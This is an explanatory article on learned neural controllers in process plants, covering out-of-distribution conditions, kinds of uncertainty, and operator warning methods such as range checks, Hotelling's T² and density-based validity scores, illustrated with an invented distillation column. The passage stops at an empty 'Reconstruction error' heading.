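# Displaying uncertainty and out-of-distribution warnings for learned plant controllers

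## Learned plant controllers and the people who supervise them

A learned plant controller is a neural network that sets operating conditions in an industrial process, such as the steam flow to a boiler or the temperature of a reactor. Engineers write the rules or equations for a conventional controller, but they train a learned one by adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs score well on recorded or simulated operation. Some refineries, gas plants and chemical works now run learned controllers on live equipment, while operators supervise from a control room.

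The network is reliable only in conditions that resemble its training data, and plant conditions change as catalysts age, feedstocks vary, and maintenance crews replace equipment. Engineers call a state that the training data do not represent *out of distribution* (OOD), although the term has several senses. An OOD warning is meant to alert the operator that the controller has entered such a state. How useful the warning is depends partly on where the controller sits in the plant and what the operator can do in response.

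### The layers of plant control

Plants stack their controls in layers. The bottom layer consists of field devices such as sensors, valves and pumps. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* explains that regulatory controllers sit above these devices and handle each variable separately. A regulatory loop reads one measurement, such as a flow, compares it with a target value (the setpoint), and moves a valve to shrink the difference. The usual algorithm is PID (proportional-integral-derivative), which computes the valve movement from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

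The next layer up is supervisory control, which the industry calls advanced process control (APC). It controls a whole unit at once by sending setpoints to the loops. Its standard tool, model predictive control (MPC), uses a model of the process to plan a series of moves, carries out only the first, and plans again at the next interval from fresh measurements. An economic optimization layer above APC sets production targets. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) gives time scales of hours or days for the economic targets and seconds for the regulatory loops. In most large plants, a distributed control system (DCS) runs the loops and supplies the data for the operator's screens.

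Safety shutdown is separate from the other layers. It has its own sensors and valves, and it cuts the heat or closes the feed when a pressure or level passes a fixed limit, whatever those layers are doing.

A learned controller usually sits in the supervisory layer and writes setpoints to the layer below. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) also describes learned controllers in the regulatory layer, where many approaches tune or extend the PID loop without replacing it. In one hierarchical design it describes, a learned agent schedules targets for a lower-level MPC system, which enforces the constraints.

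The controller's supervisory position determines what its errors look like. When it goes wrong outside its training data, it writes a poor setpoint, and the regulatory loop, still working normally, holds the plant there as tightly as it would at a good one. The shutdown system does not act until the plant is near a hard limit. Before then, across a wide range of conditions, product can drift off specification or equipment can run badly, and correction depends mostly on ordinary alarms and the operator.

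### Policies and optimizers

Learned controllers come in two main kinds. One is the trained policy, a function u = π(x) from the plant's state to an action, where x contains the current measurements and u the control inputs. Reinforcement learning finds the policy by trial and error. The policy acts in a simulated plant, each step receives a penalty (for missing a target, say, or using energy), and the training algorithm changes the weights to lower the expected total penalty. In the notation of Bloor and colleagues, it minimises E[Σ φ(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1})], where φ is the penalty for one step, subject to limits on the actions and a required probability of staying within limits on the state. Training happens before deployment. On the live plant, a single pass through the network turns measurements into setpoints without producing a forecast.

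The other kind of controller searches for moves while the plant runs. Its network predicts the next state from the present state and action, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). At each interval an optimizer tries many candidate sequences of moves in this model, adds up the predicted penalties for each, and sends the plant the first move of the sequence with the lowest total. This is MPC with a neural network in place of the engineer's equations. Anyone can compare the model's prediction with the plant a minute later. But the search also covers moves that no operator has ever made, and the optimizer picks the sequence with the lowest predicted penalty even if the prediction is wrong.

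Commercial systems can combine the two by fitting a neural model first and then training a policy inside it.

### Where the training data come from

Much of the data comes from the historian, the database that stores a plant's past measurements, setpoints and valve positions. A historian may hold years of readings but cover few distinct situations, because operators repeat what works and avoid trouble.

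A simulator can fill some of the gaps in a plant's data. Evonik, the German chemical company, built its COMPAS models this way because historical data capture only a fraction of possible plant states, and some states have never occurred. Its engineers built a simulation from physical models, checked it against operating data, ran more than a million scenarios and trained networks to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. A network trained this way also learns the simulator's errors. Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues (2023), at TU Dortmund and Bayer, mention the same approach for plants whose own data are not rich enough, but add that building an accurate simulator still takes effort.

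### Controllers in use

Big West Oil, a refiner in Utah, runs a learned controller on the debutaniser, a distillation column in its catalytic cracking unit. Legrande (2025), a technical specialist at the refinery, described it in the trade magazine PTQ with a co-author from Imubit, which supplied the controller, so both had an interest in its success. The team first built "inferentials", fitted formulas that estimate slowly sampled quantities from continuous measurements. They then trained a deep neural network on historical data to simulate the column, and trained a policy in that simulator over hundreds of thousands of runs. The policy adjusts the heat supplied at the bottom of the column and the temperature at the reflux return near the top. The column was undersized and ran almost constantly at or near the point of flooding, where rising vapour stops liquid from draining down and the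 separation fails, so operators had been running it cautiously. The article reports that throughput rose 2% with the controller on.

The article also claims that the policy learns from hypothetical scenarios as well as from everything in the plant's recorded history. But the hypothetical runs take place inside the neural model, which learned from the same history, so they give the policy more practice but no new evidence about how the column behaves in conditions where nobody has run it. Imubit's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* says that first principles guide the fitting of its models, which would help to the extent that the physics constrains the model in those conditions.

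Big West's controller works in closed loop, writing its setpoints to the plant without waiting for a person. In advisory operation, also known as open loop, the system displays a recommendation and the operator decides whether to enter it. Evonik's COMPAS is advisory. A dashboard shows operators its recommended operating points for a column that separates 1-butene from similar molecules. Evonik researchers reported in a paper that daily steam use fell by 6% on average after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. Evonik is now working on sending the recommendations automatically to its control systems.

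Suppliers tend to treat advisory operation as a stage on the way to closed loop, and Imubit calls it a "way-station". When Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot in Singapore, they began in open loop and left any decision about deployment until after a review. The American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, are more cautious about closed loop. Their *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* advises plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. In advisory operation, an out-of-distribution warning can appear beside the recommendation before anything has moved, whereas in closed loop the setpoint has often changed by the time the warning appears.

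Another closed-loop case is the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and then connected them to the existing DCS. The underlying safety and interlock functions stayed intact, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. In initial results that Yokogawa was still evaluating, the unit used 10% to 15% less amine (the solvent) and steam, and operators intervened manually far less often.

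The announcement also defines autonomous control AI as able to handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not encountered before. It gives no measure of that extent, which an operator at the console would need.

### What the operator sees and can do

A console operator watches part of the plant on several screens. Graphics show the equipment with live values, and trends plot each measurement against its setpoint over recent hours. An alarm list shows the abnormal conditions that the DCS has detected. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* reports, using figures from the software supplier Emerson, that alarms at the Romanian refinery fell from more than 2 million a month to fewer than 50,000. Even 50,000 a month is more than one a minute across the site. Industry guidance limits how many alarms one operator should receive, and any new warning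 about the learned controller has to fit within that limit.

Each regulatory loop has a mode switch. In manual mode, the operator sets the valve position directly. In automatic mode, the loop follows a setpoint the operator enters. In a third mode, called cascade or remote, the setpoint comes from the layer above. A supervisory learned controller acts through this third mode. Switching the learned controller off typically returns the loops to automatic at the last setpoint they received, so a poor setpoint stays in effect until someone changes it.

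Operators can steer the controller without switching it off. Engineers set the outer limits on its setpoints, and operators enter constraints and targets within those limits. Operator training at Big West covered this task and how to interpret the controller's moves. The operators later practised handling upsets, such as feed changes and loss of cooling, on an offline copy of the controller's models. This practice is probably useful, but where the plant's history contains few such upsets, the simulated response is an extrapolation.

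Takeover means that the operator assumes control, either by hand or by switching to a fallback controller, a simpler one that the plant's staff already trust. *Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box Models* (2019) describes a small laboratory energy plant with a rule-based fallback controller that can run the equipment independently if the top-level optimizer fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend providing for a return to conventional automation or manual operation, and ask owners to define thresholds that trigger it. Imubit states that operators can take over its controllers at any time. The article in PTQ advises suppliers to build the deepest trust with operations staff, since they are the ones who can turn the technology off. None of this gives the operator a reason to act at a particular moment. A software crash is obvious, but a controller that is still working in unfamiliar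 conditions keeps sending setpoints.

### An invented column

The distillation column described next and all its numbers are invented. It separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. A steam-heated reboiler at the bottom sends vapour up the column, a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid, and part of that liquid, the reflux, flows down again. More steam and reflux sharpen the separation but raise the energy bill, and too much of both floods the column.

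A learned controller writes setpoints for a distillation column's reflux flow and reboiler steam every minute. The plant's engineers fitted a neural model of the column to three years of historian data, trained the controller's policy inside that model, and kept the model. Over those three years, the feed rate ranged from 40 to 60 tonnes an hour, and the temperature at one point in the column rose with it from about 110 to 120 °C. This happened because the upstream unit sends heavier material, which boils at a higher temperature, whenever it runs harder. The historian holds about 1.6 million one-minute records, and nearly all of them lie along one line on a plot of temperature against feed rate.

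### Why the network always gives an answer

Suppose the unit upstream switches to a lighter feedstock, and the column now receives 58 tonnes of feed an hour at a temperature of 112 °C. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the three years of training data contain no minute with both. The controller still writes a reflux setpoint, with the usual number of decimal places.

A neural network produces an output for any numerical input because it is a fixed chain of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple curve. A lookup table built from the historian would have an empty cell at 58 tonnes and 112 °C, but the network still computes an output there. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs good on the training data, and the outputs for all other inputs are a by-product.

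A simplified calculation shows how arbitrary the by-product can be. Suppose the best reflux rate in the historian was always 0.8 times the feed rate. In these data the temperature equals 90 plus half the feed rate, so a second formula, 1.6 times the temperature minus 144, gives exactly the same reflux for every record. But at 58 tonnes an hour and 112 °C, the first formula gives 46.4 tonnes an hour and the second gives 35.2. Because both fit the data equally well, training could settle on either formula or a blend of them, depending on accidents such as the random weights it started from. A real network computes curves instead of straight lines, so its answer might fall between these figures or well outside them.

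Because engineers confine the outputs to a permitted range, even an arbitrary answer looks like a normal setpoint. Some policies produce a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, but the distribution's width comes from the same weights and can be just as arbitrary as its centre. The linear models in conventional APC have the same weakness, since they extrapolate too, but an engineer can read their coefficients and judge how far to trust them. That is much harder with a deep network.

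The regulatory loop then brings the reflux flow to its setpoint. On the operator's trend, the flow line matches the setpoint whether it settles at 46.4 or 35.2 tonnes an hour.

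## What it means for a controller to be outside its training data

In a plant, "out of distribution" can describe at least five conditions. They have different causes and need different responses, and in some of them the controller's readings still look normal. The invented column can illustrate each one. Its controller's training data lie along a line from 40 tonnes of feed an hour at 110 °C to 60 tonnes an hour at 120 °C.

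### Five ways to leave the training data

The easiest condition to detect is a value outside its recorded range. Suppose the feed rate rises to 66 tonnes an hour and the temperature follows its usual pattern to 123 °C. Both readings exceed the historian's maximums, so a check against the recorded limits catches them. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) expresses how far a value lies outside its range as a percentage of the training span, and moves one input at a time beyond its range to measure how quickly a reactor model loses accuracy. The column's recorded feed rates span 20 tonnes an hour, so 66 is 30% of the span above the maximum. The two reflux formulas that fitted the historian data equally well still agree here, at 52.8 tonnes an hour, because the feed rate and temperature still follow the same line. Both formulas are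 wrong, however, if the column floods above 62 tonnes of feed an hour.

A range check passes a combination of inputs that never appears in the records if each value is ordinary on its own. The lighter feedstock produced such a combination, with 58 tonnes an hour at 112 °C. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) note in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* that most earlier studies limited each input separately, although industrial data usually do not fill the box those limits define. The column's records lie only along the diagonal of its box.

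A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every record. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull excludes the lighter feedstock, but it can still contain a gap. Suppose a feed pump vibrates at around 50 tonnes an hour, so operators have always kept the rate below 48 or above 52. A state of 50 tonnes an hour and 115 °C then lies on the familiar line between two groups of records, but no record is close to it. A network typically interpolates smoothly across the gap, which is adequate if the process also changes smoothly there, but nobody can confirm that from the plant's data.

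Gaps of this kind occur in data from real plants. Schweidtmann and colleagues examined about 10,000 samples from a sulfur recovery unit at Priolo, in Italy. They grew a ball around each data point and recorded which holes and separate clusters persisted as the balls expanded. In the 20-dimensional space of their networks' inputs, they found several lasting holes and a detached cluster.

A plant's dynamics can also change while its readings stay familiar. Deposits on the column's trays narrow the passages for vapour, so flooding starts at a lower reflux rate than before. The controller reads 52 tonnes an hour and 116 °C, as it has many times, and writes its usual reflux setpoint of 41.6 tonnes an hour, which now floods the column. In the notation x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), the state and action are familiar but f has changed. A new catalyst also changes f for a reactor. Comparing x with the historian's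 data cannot detect such a change unless x includes a measurement that the change affects, such as the pressure drop across the trays. Comparing predictions with outcomes is more likely to detect it.

A faulty sensor can make a plant in a familiar state look unfamiliar. Suppose the feed is at 58 tonnes an hour and 119 °C, a common state, but the thermometer has drifted and reads 112 °C. The controller receives the same numbers as it did with the lighter feedstock. The best reflux is still 46.4 tonnes an hour, but a network that had learned the temperature formula would output 35.2. A warning would be justified in both cases, but the drifted thermometer calls for an instrument technician, while the lighter feedstock calls for a new operating point. A faulty sensor can also hide an unfamiliar state. If the thermometer sticks at 116 °C while the feed rate stays at 52 tonnes an hour, the readings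 remain familiar however far the real temperature moves.

### How an optimizer finds unfamiliar states

Feedstock changes and deposits arise outside the controller, but a controller's own moves can also take the plant into unfamiliar states. In *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (2003), Turner and Guiver explained why this happens with model predictive control. The controller's plan may change one input while a disturbance stays constant, but the two moved together in the historical data, so the planned path crosses regions with few records. On the column, operators have always raised reflux and steam together, so a plan that raises only reflux would enter such a region.

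The optimizer also tends to choose moves because the model underestimates their cost. Suppose it compares 100 candidate moves, each with a true cost of 100 units. The model's predictions are off by up to 2 units in either direction for the 50 moves near the training data, and by up to 20 units for the 50 moves far from it. The lowest prediction, about 81 units, will almost certainly be for a move far from the data, and the true cost of that move will still be 100.

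Schweidtmann and colleagues showed the effect with a known mathematical function. They trained small networks on eight two-dimensional data sets and used an optimizer to search for the lowest predicted value. On a banana-shaped data set, with the search confined to the convex hull, the optimizer returned a point in the empty space inside the curve. The network predicted −5.2 there, but the true value was about 3.3, an error of 8.52. When the researchers confined the search to a boundary that followed the data's shape, the error at the returned point fell to 0.11. On some of the other data sets, the hull worked about as well as the closer boundary.

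A boundary like this keeps the optimizer's moves near the data but does not constrain the feedstock. A policy trained inside a neural model can learn the same bias, because training reinforces any action the model scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers divide the uncertainty in a prediction into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, such as noise in the process or its sensors, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. At 55 tonnes an hour and 117.5 °C, the historian holds thousands of records, and the product's purity still varies among them because the feed's composition fluctuates. That variation is aleatoric, and more records of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of it but would not reduce it. At 58 tonnes an hour and 112 °C, the historian holds no records, so the uncertainty about the best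 reflux is mainly epistemic.

A controller that ignores aleatoric uncertainty can violate constraints even when it has plenty of training data. *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (2025) describes simulations of a crystallizer whose particle sizes vary randomly. A predictive controller using a standard network had a constraint-violation rate above 30%, even though 50,000 training points kept approximation errors small.

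The division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the plant measures. An analyser for feed composition would explain some of the variation in purity, and *JUCAL* (2026) describes added measurements as a way to reduce uncertainty that otherwise looks irreducible. But *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a new variable also adds a dimension, so the same records are spread through a larger space with more empty regions, and epistemic uncertainty rises.

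Epistemic uncertainty is often defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove, without specifying where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data from the usual source may never reduce it. In his example, a hidden yes-or-no value determines the outcomes in a region that training never samples and has no influence elsewhere. One sample from that region reveals the value, but no number of ordinary samples can. The column has the same problem. Another three years of operation along the old line could not distinguish the formula based on feed rate from the one based on temperature, but a careful trial at 58 tonnes an hour and 112 °C could.

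Even specialists don't agree on the vocabulary. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty through density, information and variance, which are different quantities. It also criticises the common claim that epistemic uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. A number labelled "epistemic uncertainty" on a control-room screen could therefore mean several things. If engineers compute it from the old data, it will probably be low for the column with fouled trays, because thousands of the old records match the column's readings.

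### The argument behind a warning

Warning an operator to intervene because the controller is out of distribution assumes that the plant's state is unfamiliar, that the controller's output is therefore unreliable, and that the operator should therefore take over. The second and third assumptions can each be false even when the one before is true.

Calling a state unfamiliar requires choosing a boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) gradually brightened test images. At one brightness level, an image classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still labelled more than 80% of the images correctly, and no rule settled whether those images were out of distribution. They also cite evidence that in data with many dimensions, such as images, even ordinary test examples lie outside the convex hull of the training data. Plant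 measurements are fewer and tend to move together, which should make the problem milder, but a controller with 20 inputs may still receive slightly new combinations of values every day.

A detector may also measure something other than familiarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that rely on a trained network's internal features, the intermediate values it uses to compute its output. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A detector based on distance between features scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

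The same thing could happen on the column. In the historian data, temperature adds no information beyond the feed rate, so training may produce a network that ignores temperature. Its internal features at 58 tonnes an hour would then be the same at 112 °C as at 119 °C, and a detector that uses those features would give no warning. A detector that compares the raw readings with the historian data would give one.

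### Unfamiliar states and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues distinguish inputs that are out of distribution from inputs that are *out of model scope*, though both are often called "out of distribution". The first depends on the training data, and the second on the particular network. A network's scope is the set of inputs for which it gives the right answer, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the true one. Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes.

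A controller rarely has a single right answer, so its scope needs a tolerance. A reasonable version is {x : |π(x) − u*(x)| ≤ ε}, where π(x) is the setpoint the policy writes, u*(x) the best setpoint and ε an acceptable difference. The column then gives an example of all four combinations:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar readings | 55 tonnes an hour and 117.5 °C, clean trays: the usual reflux of 44 works. No warning, correctly. | 52 tonnes an hour and 116 °C, fouled trays: the usual reflux of 41.6 floods the column. No warning, though the operator needs one. |
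| Unfamiliar readings | 58 tonnes an hour and 112 °C: the controller writes 46.4, which is what the light feed needs. A needless warning. | 58 tonnes an hour and 112 °C: the controller writes 35.2, but the light feed needs 46.4. A correct warning. |

To find out how often the two questions have different answers, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using the known origin of each image. They tested it on 27 data sets, with two networks each, and counted how many of the networks' errors it caught. Some sets contained objects from classes the networks had never learned, so every answer on those objects was wrong. The median share of errors caught in these sets was still below 93%, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. The share was lower for altered images, such as blurred ones, and many of the answers the detector rejected in those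 sets were correct.

The percentages come from image classifiers and depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, so they do not predict a miss rate for a plant, but the same reasoning applies. Guérin and colleagues recommend testing monitors directly on whether they catch errors, which is easy when each image has a correct label. On a live plant, nobody knows u*(x) at the moment of decision, which is the main reason to use unfamiliarity as a substitute.

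How well an input's unfamiliarity predicts a network's error depends on the network. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Dynamic Process Operations with Limited Physical Knowledge* (2024) compares ordinary networks with networks whose training also penalises violations of known physical equations. The training runs started at reactant concentrations between 2.14 and 2.57 moles per litre, and the extrapolation runs started between 1.71 and 2.14. The physics-informed networks had much lower errors in the new range, and the one with the most physics lost the least accuracy between the ordinary test and the extrapolation. A detector that checked only the starting concentrations would have given every network the same score, because those values were equally unfamiliar to all of them.

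Other results agree, though all come from simulations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design*, report accurate predictions inside and outside the sampled operating range of a methyl acetate process. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a network that imitates a predictive controller on a reactor. Over 16,000 evaluations, from 100 starting states absent from its training data, the network stayed within a prescribed distance of the original controller's output and violated no constraints. That limit only covers how closely the network imitates the controller, so if fouling makes the original controller's model badly wrong, the network will still reproduce its bad setpoints.

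Training a network to give low-confidence outputs on unfamiliar inputs can cause errors on inputs it would otherwise have handled correctly. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier this way on a collection of outliers, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

### Networks built to extrapolate

An ordinary network's behaviour far from its training data is sometimes predictable. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that outputs often drift towards a constant, close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the inputs. For the column's policy, that constant might be the average reflux, about 40 tonnes an hour. At a feed rate of 80 tonnes an hour, the old ratio gives a reflux of 64 tonnes an hour, so a drift towards 40 would probably be harmful.

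Turner and Guiver objected to neural networks in plant control largely because of how the networks extrapolate. Both worked for AspenTech, a supplier of control software, and were presenting its alternative. They were concerned about the process gain, the change in an output per unit change in an input. The tanh function, a common building block of neural networks, flattens out for large inputs, so the model's gain falls to zero. A predictive controller that works backwards from the gain then calculates an enormous move. If the gain has the wrong sign, the controller closes a valve it should open.

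Turner and Guiver's bounded-derivative network replaces tanh with a function based on its integral, of the form log(cosh(x)) + βx. Its slope is tanh(x) + β, which lies between β − 1 and β + 1. With β = 1.1, the slope stays between 0.1 and 2.1, so it never reaches zero or changes sign. Far from the centre, the curve approaches a straight line. Engineers can calculate similar limits for the whole network and enforce them during training. Turner and Guiver reported more than 30 applications in polymer production, including a polyethylene plant at Gelsenkirchen in Germany.

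A known limit on the gain can narrow the range of possible answers in an unfamiliar state. Suppose the column's engineers know that each extra tonne of feed needs at least 0.5 tonnes more reflux at a fixed temperature. That excludes the pure temperature formula and most blends close to it. For the lighter feedstock, the remaining blends of the two formulas give between 42.2 and 46.4 tonnes an hour, instead of between 35.2 and 46.4. This narrower range is reliable only if the engineers are right to assume that the limit holds for the new feed.

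Another approach is to test how far beyond its training data a controller still works. *A Systematic Approach for Controlling Processes Outside the Training Region* (2023), presented at AIChE's annual meeting, first fits a boundary around the model's domain of applicability, the region its training data support. The researchers then start the controller from random states at different distances outside the boundary to find the margin within which it can still control the process. Beyond that margin, they linearly extrapolate only the neurons that have left their own tested range. They demonstrate the method on a simulated stirred-tank reactor.

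A tested margin is a better place for a warning than the edge of the training data because it is based on the controller's performance. Its validity depends on the simulator or plant used for the test. Deposits in the plant can shrink the region where the controller works without changing the boundary on the screen.

### Whether taking over would help

A controller with an unreliable output may still be the best one available. The operators' experience of the column comes largely from the same three years that the historian covers, so they have never run it at 58 tonnes an hour and 112 °C either. A fallback controller may have the same limitation, since engineers usually tune it on normal operation. If the column's fallback holds reflux at 0.8 times the feed rate, it will set reflux to 46.4 tonnes an hour with the lighter feedstock. The historian contains no evidence that this figure is better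 than 35.2.

Takeover is worthwhile when E[C_alternative] + C_switch < E[C_learned], where E[C_alternative] is the expected cost of running under the operator or fallback, C_switch is the cost of the changeover, and E[C_learned] is the expected cost of leaving the learned controller on. An out-of-distribution score is only indirectly informative about E[C_learned] and gives no estimate of the other two terms.

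Operators can get information that the controller lacks, for example by phoning the upstream unit to ask whether the feedstock has changed or by sending a sample to the laboratory. They can also reason from general knowledge of distillation about how a lighter feed will behave. The fallback's advantage is that engineers can work out in advance what it will do, even in a state where they do not know the right action.

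Which alternative is better also depends on what caused the warning. When the feed rate reaches 66 tonnes an hour, the operator may be able to cut it back to 60 and leave the learned controller running. When the thermometer has drifted, the ratio-based fallback works normally because it does not use the temperature, but a fallback that does would be affected by the drift. When deposits have fouled the trays, switching to the ratio controller changes nothing, because at 52 tonnes of feed an hour it sets the reflux to 41.6 tonnes, the same setpoint that was flooding the column.

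## Historian coverage and density estimates

The simplest warning signals compare the plant's current readings with recorded ones. Engineers can compute them for any learned controller because the calculation requires only the training data, not the network's internals. These signals all measure coverage, the extent to which the training data contain examples near the current operating point, but with different definitions of "near".

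### Range checks and Hotelling's T²

A range check is easy to interpret because the warning identifies the measurement that has gone out of range. But it passes unfamiliar combinations of in-range values, such as those from the column's lighter feedstock, and this weakness gets worse as the number of measurements grows. On the plot of temperature against feed rate, a band 2 °C wide around the line of records takes up about a fifth of the box that the two ranges define. If a controller has ten such pairs of measurements and the pairs vary independently, the records occupy about a ten-millionth of the 20-dimensional box that a range check accepts.

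Hotelling's T² takes account of how measurements move together. The calculation starts by standardizing each reading: subtract the average, then divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the records spread around that average. Suppose the column's feed rate averages 50 tonnes an hour with a standard deviation of 4, and the temperature averages 115 °C with a standard deviation of 2. Real readings scatter a little around the line, so suppose also that their correlation is 0.95, where 1 would put every record exactly on it. For a standardized feed rate a and temperature b,

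T² = (a² + b² − 2 × 0.95 × ab) / (1 − 0.95²).

The term containing ab lowers the score when both readings are high or both are low, which is normal for this column, and raises it when one is high and the other low. At 58 tonnes an hour and 119 °C, both readings are 2 standard deviations above average, and T² is about 4.1. At 58 tonnes an hour and 111 °C, the temperature is 2 standard deviations below average, and T² is 160. Both states pass the range checks. If the readings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 99% of states score below 9.2, so a limit at that value accepts the first state and rejects the second. It also rejects the lighter feedstock, which scores 123 at 112 °C.

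For a vector x of any number of measurements, T² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ), where μ is the vector of averages and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. The square root of T² is the Mahalanobis distance.

All states with the same T² lie on an ellipse around the average, so a single ellipse has to describe the plant's whole history. Kramer, Leonard and Ungar warned in *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, a patent first filed in 1991, that the Mahalanobis distance strictly suits only Gaussian data and works poorly on lopsided data or several clusters. For example, the column's vibrating feed pump leaves a gap in the records, and the middle of that gap, at 50 tonnes an hour and 115 °C, is the average of the records. T² there is therefore zero, the score for the most familiar state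 possible.

### Nearest records and density

The nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the current state is from the closest record, usually in standard deviations. In the middle of the pump's gap, the closest records are at 48 tonnes an hour and 114 °C, and at 52 tonnes an hour and 116 °C. Each is half a standard deviation away in both measurements, which gives a distance of 0.71. With 1.6 million records, an ordinary operating minute would have a neighbour within about a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the gap stands out.

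A few bad records can make this measure fail. Suppose a faulty thermometer read 112 °C for one hour two years ago, while the feed rate was 58 tonnes an hour. The historian holds 60 records from that hour. When the lighter feedstock later brings the column to the same temperature and feed rate, the distance to the nearest record is zero. Measuring the distance to the tenth-nearest record, a common precaution, would not help, because that record comes from the same hour.

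A kernel density estimate is less sensitive to this problem because it takes account of how many records are nearby. It places a small bump over every record and adds up their heights at the present state. With Gaussian bumps, the density is proportional to

(1/N) Σ exp(−dᵢ² / 2h²),

where N is the number of records, dᵢ the distance to record i, and h the bandwidth, which sets the width of the bumps. Sixty records out of 1.6 million produce only a low density, so the faulty hour would not make the lighter feedstock look common.

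The result depends heavily on the bandwidth, h. If h is 1 standard deviation, a record 0.71 away contributes 78% of its bump's height, so the bumps on both sides fill the pump's gap and hide it. If h is 0.1, the same record contributes almost nothing and the gap is obvious, but normal states in sparse parts of the history also look unfamiliar.

Density measures how often the plant visited a state, which is different from how much the controller could learn there. A week of steady running adds 10,080 nearly identical records and raises the density around one point. A one-day trial at a new feed composition adds only 1,440 records, less than a thousandth of the column's total, but may contain the most informative data in the historian.

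### Density monitors in the 1990s

In 1992, Kramer and colleagues published a design that built a density estimate into the network that made the predictions. Later researchers called it the Validity Index Network. It uses radial basis function units, each with an activation, a_h, that is close to 1 for inputs near the unit's centre and falls towards zero farther away. Training places the centres among clusters of data, so the same units can show where the data are.

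For each unit, the method calculates a local density ρ_h, the share of the training points near the unit divided by the volume it covers. The density at a new input x is then

ρ(x) = Σ a_h ρ_h / (Σ a_h + 1 − max a_h).

Near a centre, the largest activation is about 1, so the last two terms cancel and the formula gives a weighted average of the nearby densities. Far from every centre, the activations approach zero, the denominator approaches 1, and ρ(x) falls to zero.

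In a one-dimensional test, the training inputs lay between −1 and 1. With the threshold set at the lowest density of any training point, the network flagged inputs below −1.1 and above 0.99 as extrapolation. A simpler measure, the largest activation alone, gave wider limits of −1.27 and 1.09. It also cannot distinguish a region with a few training points from one with thousands.

The network also computed a confidence interval for each prediction from its errors on nearby examples withheld during training. Far outside the data, this interval settles at the width it has for the nearest unit. On the column, such an error bar would look as reassuring at 80 tonnes of feed an hour as at 60. The density score would reveal the extrapolation, so an operator would need both numbers.

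Kramer and colleagues applied the design to a simulated chemical reactor. They trained their network on 114 examples from an hour of simulated operation, during which the feed temperature varied randomly between 370 and 430 K. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop studied the same question for a physical measurement, the flow in oil pipelines. He proposed a numerical measure of novelty and examined how it related to the reliability of a network that monitors this flow. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) describes the application, which measures mixtures of oil, water and gas from outside the pipe.

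*An incipient fault detection system* (Muñoz and Sanz-Bobi, 1998) applies a related network to the condenser of a coal-fired power plant. The network estimates both the plant's expected behaviour and the density of the training data, and the system detects faults by comparing actual behaviour with the prediction. The density estimate is useful because a mismatch in a region with few records may come from the model rather than the condenser.

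*Method for operating a neural network with missing and/or incomplete data*, a patent first filed in November 1992, connects a density score directly to the controls. In it, Keeler, Hartman and Ferguson describe a "validity model" for Pavilion Technologies, later part of Rockwell Automation. The model divides the input space into regions and counts the training points in each. For a new input, it adds up the counts of nearby regions, giving less weight to more distant ones, subtracts a constant, and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

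The system then compares this validity value with thresholds that engineers set. If the value is too low, the system rejects the network's recommended control change. It can also apply part of the change, such as 50% at one threshold, 25% at the next and none at a third. Suppose the column's reflux is at 46.4 tonnes an hour when the lighter feedstock arrives, and the controller recommends lowering it to 35.2. Applying half the change would lower the reflux to 40.8, and blocking the change would leave it at 46.4, which is the correct value for the lighter feedstock. But if the new conditions do require a large change, blocking it keeps the plant at the wrong setpoint.

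### Reconstruction error

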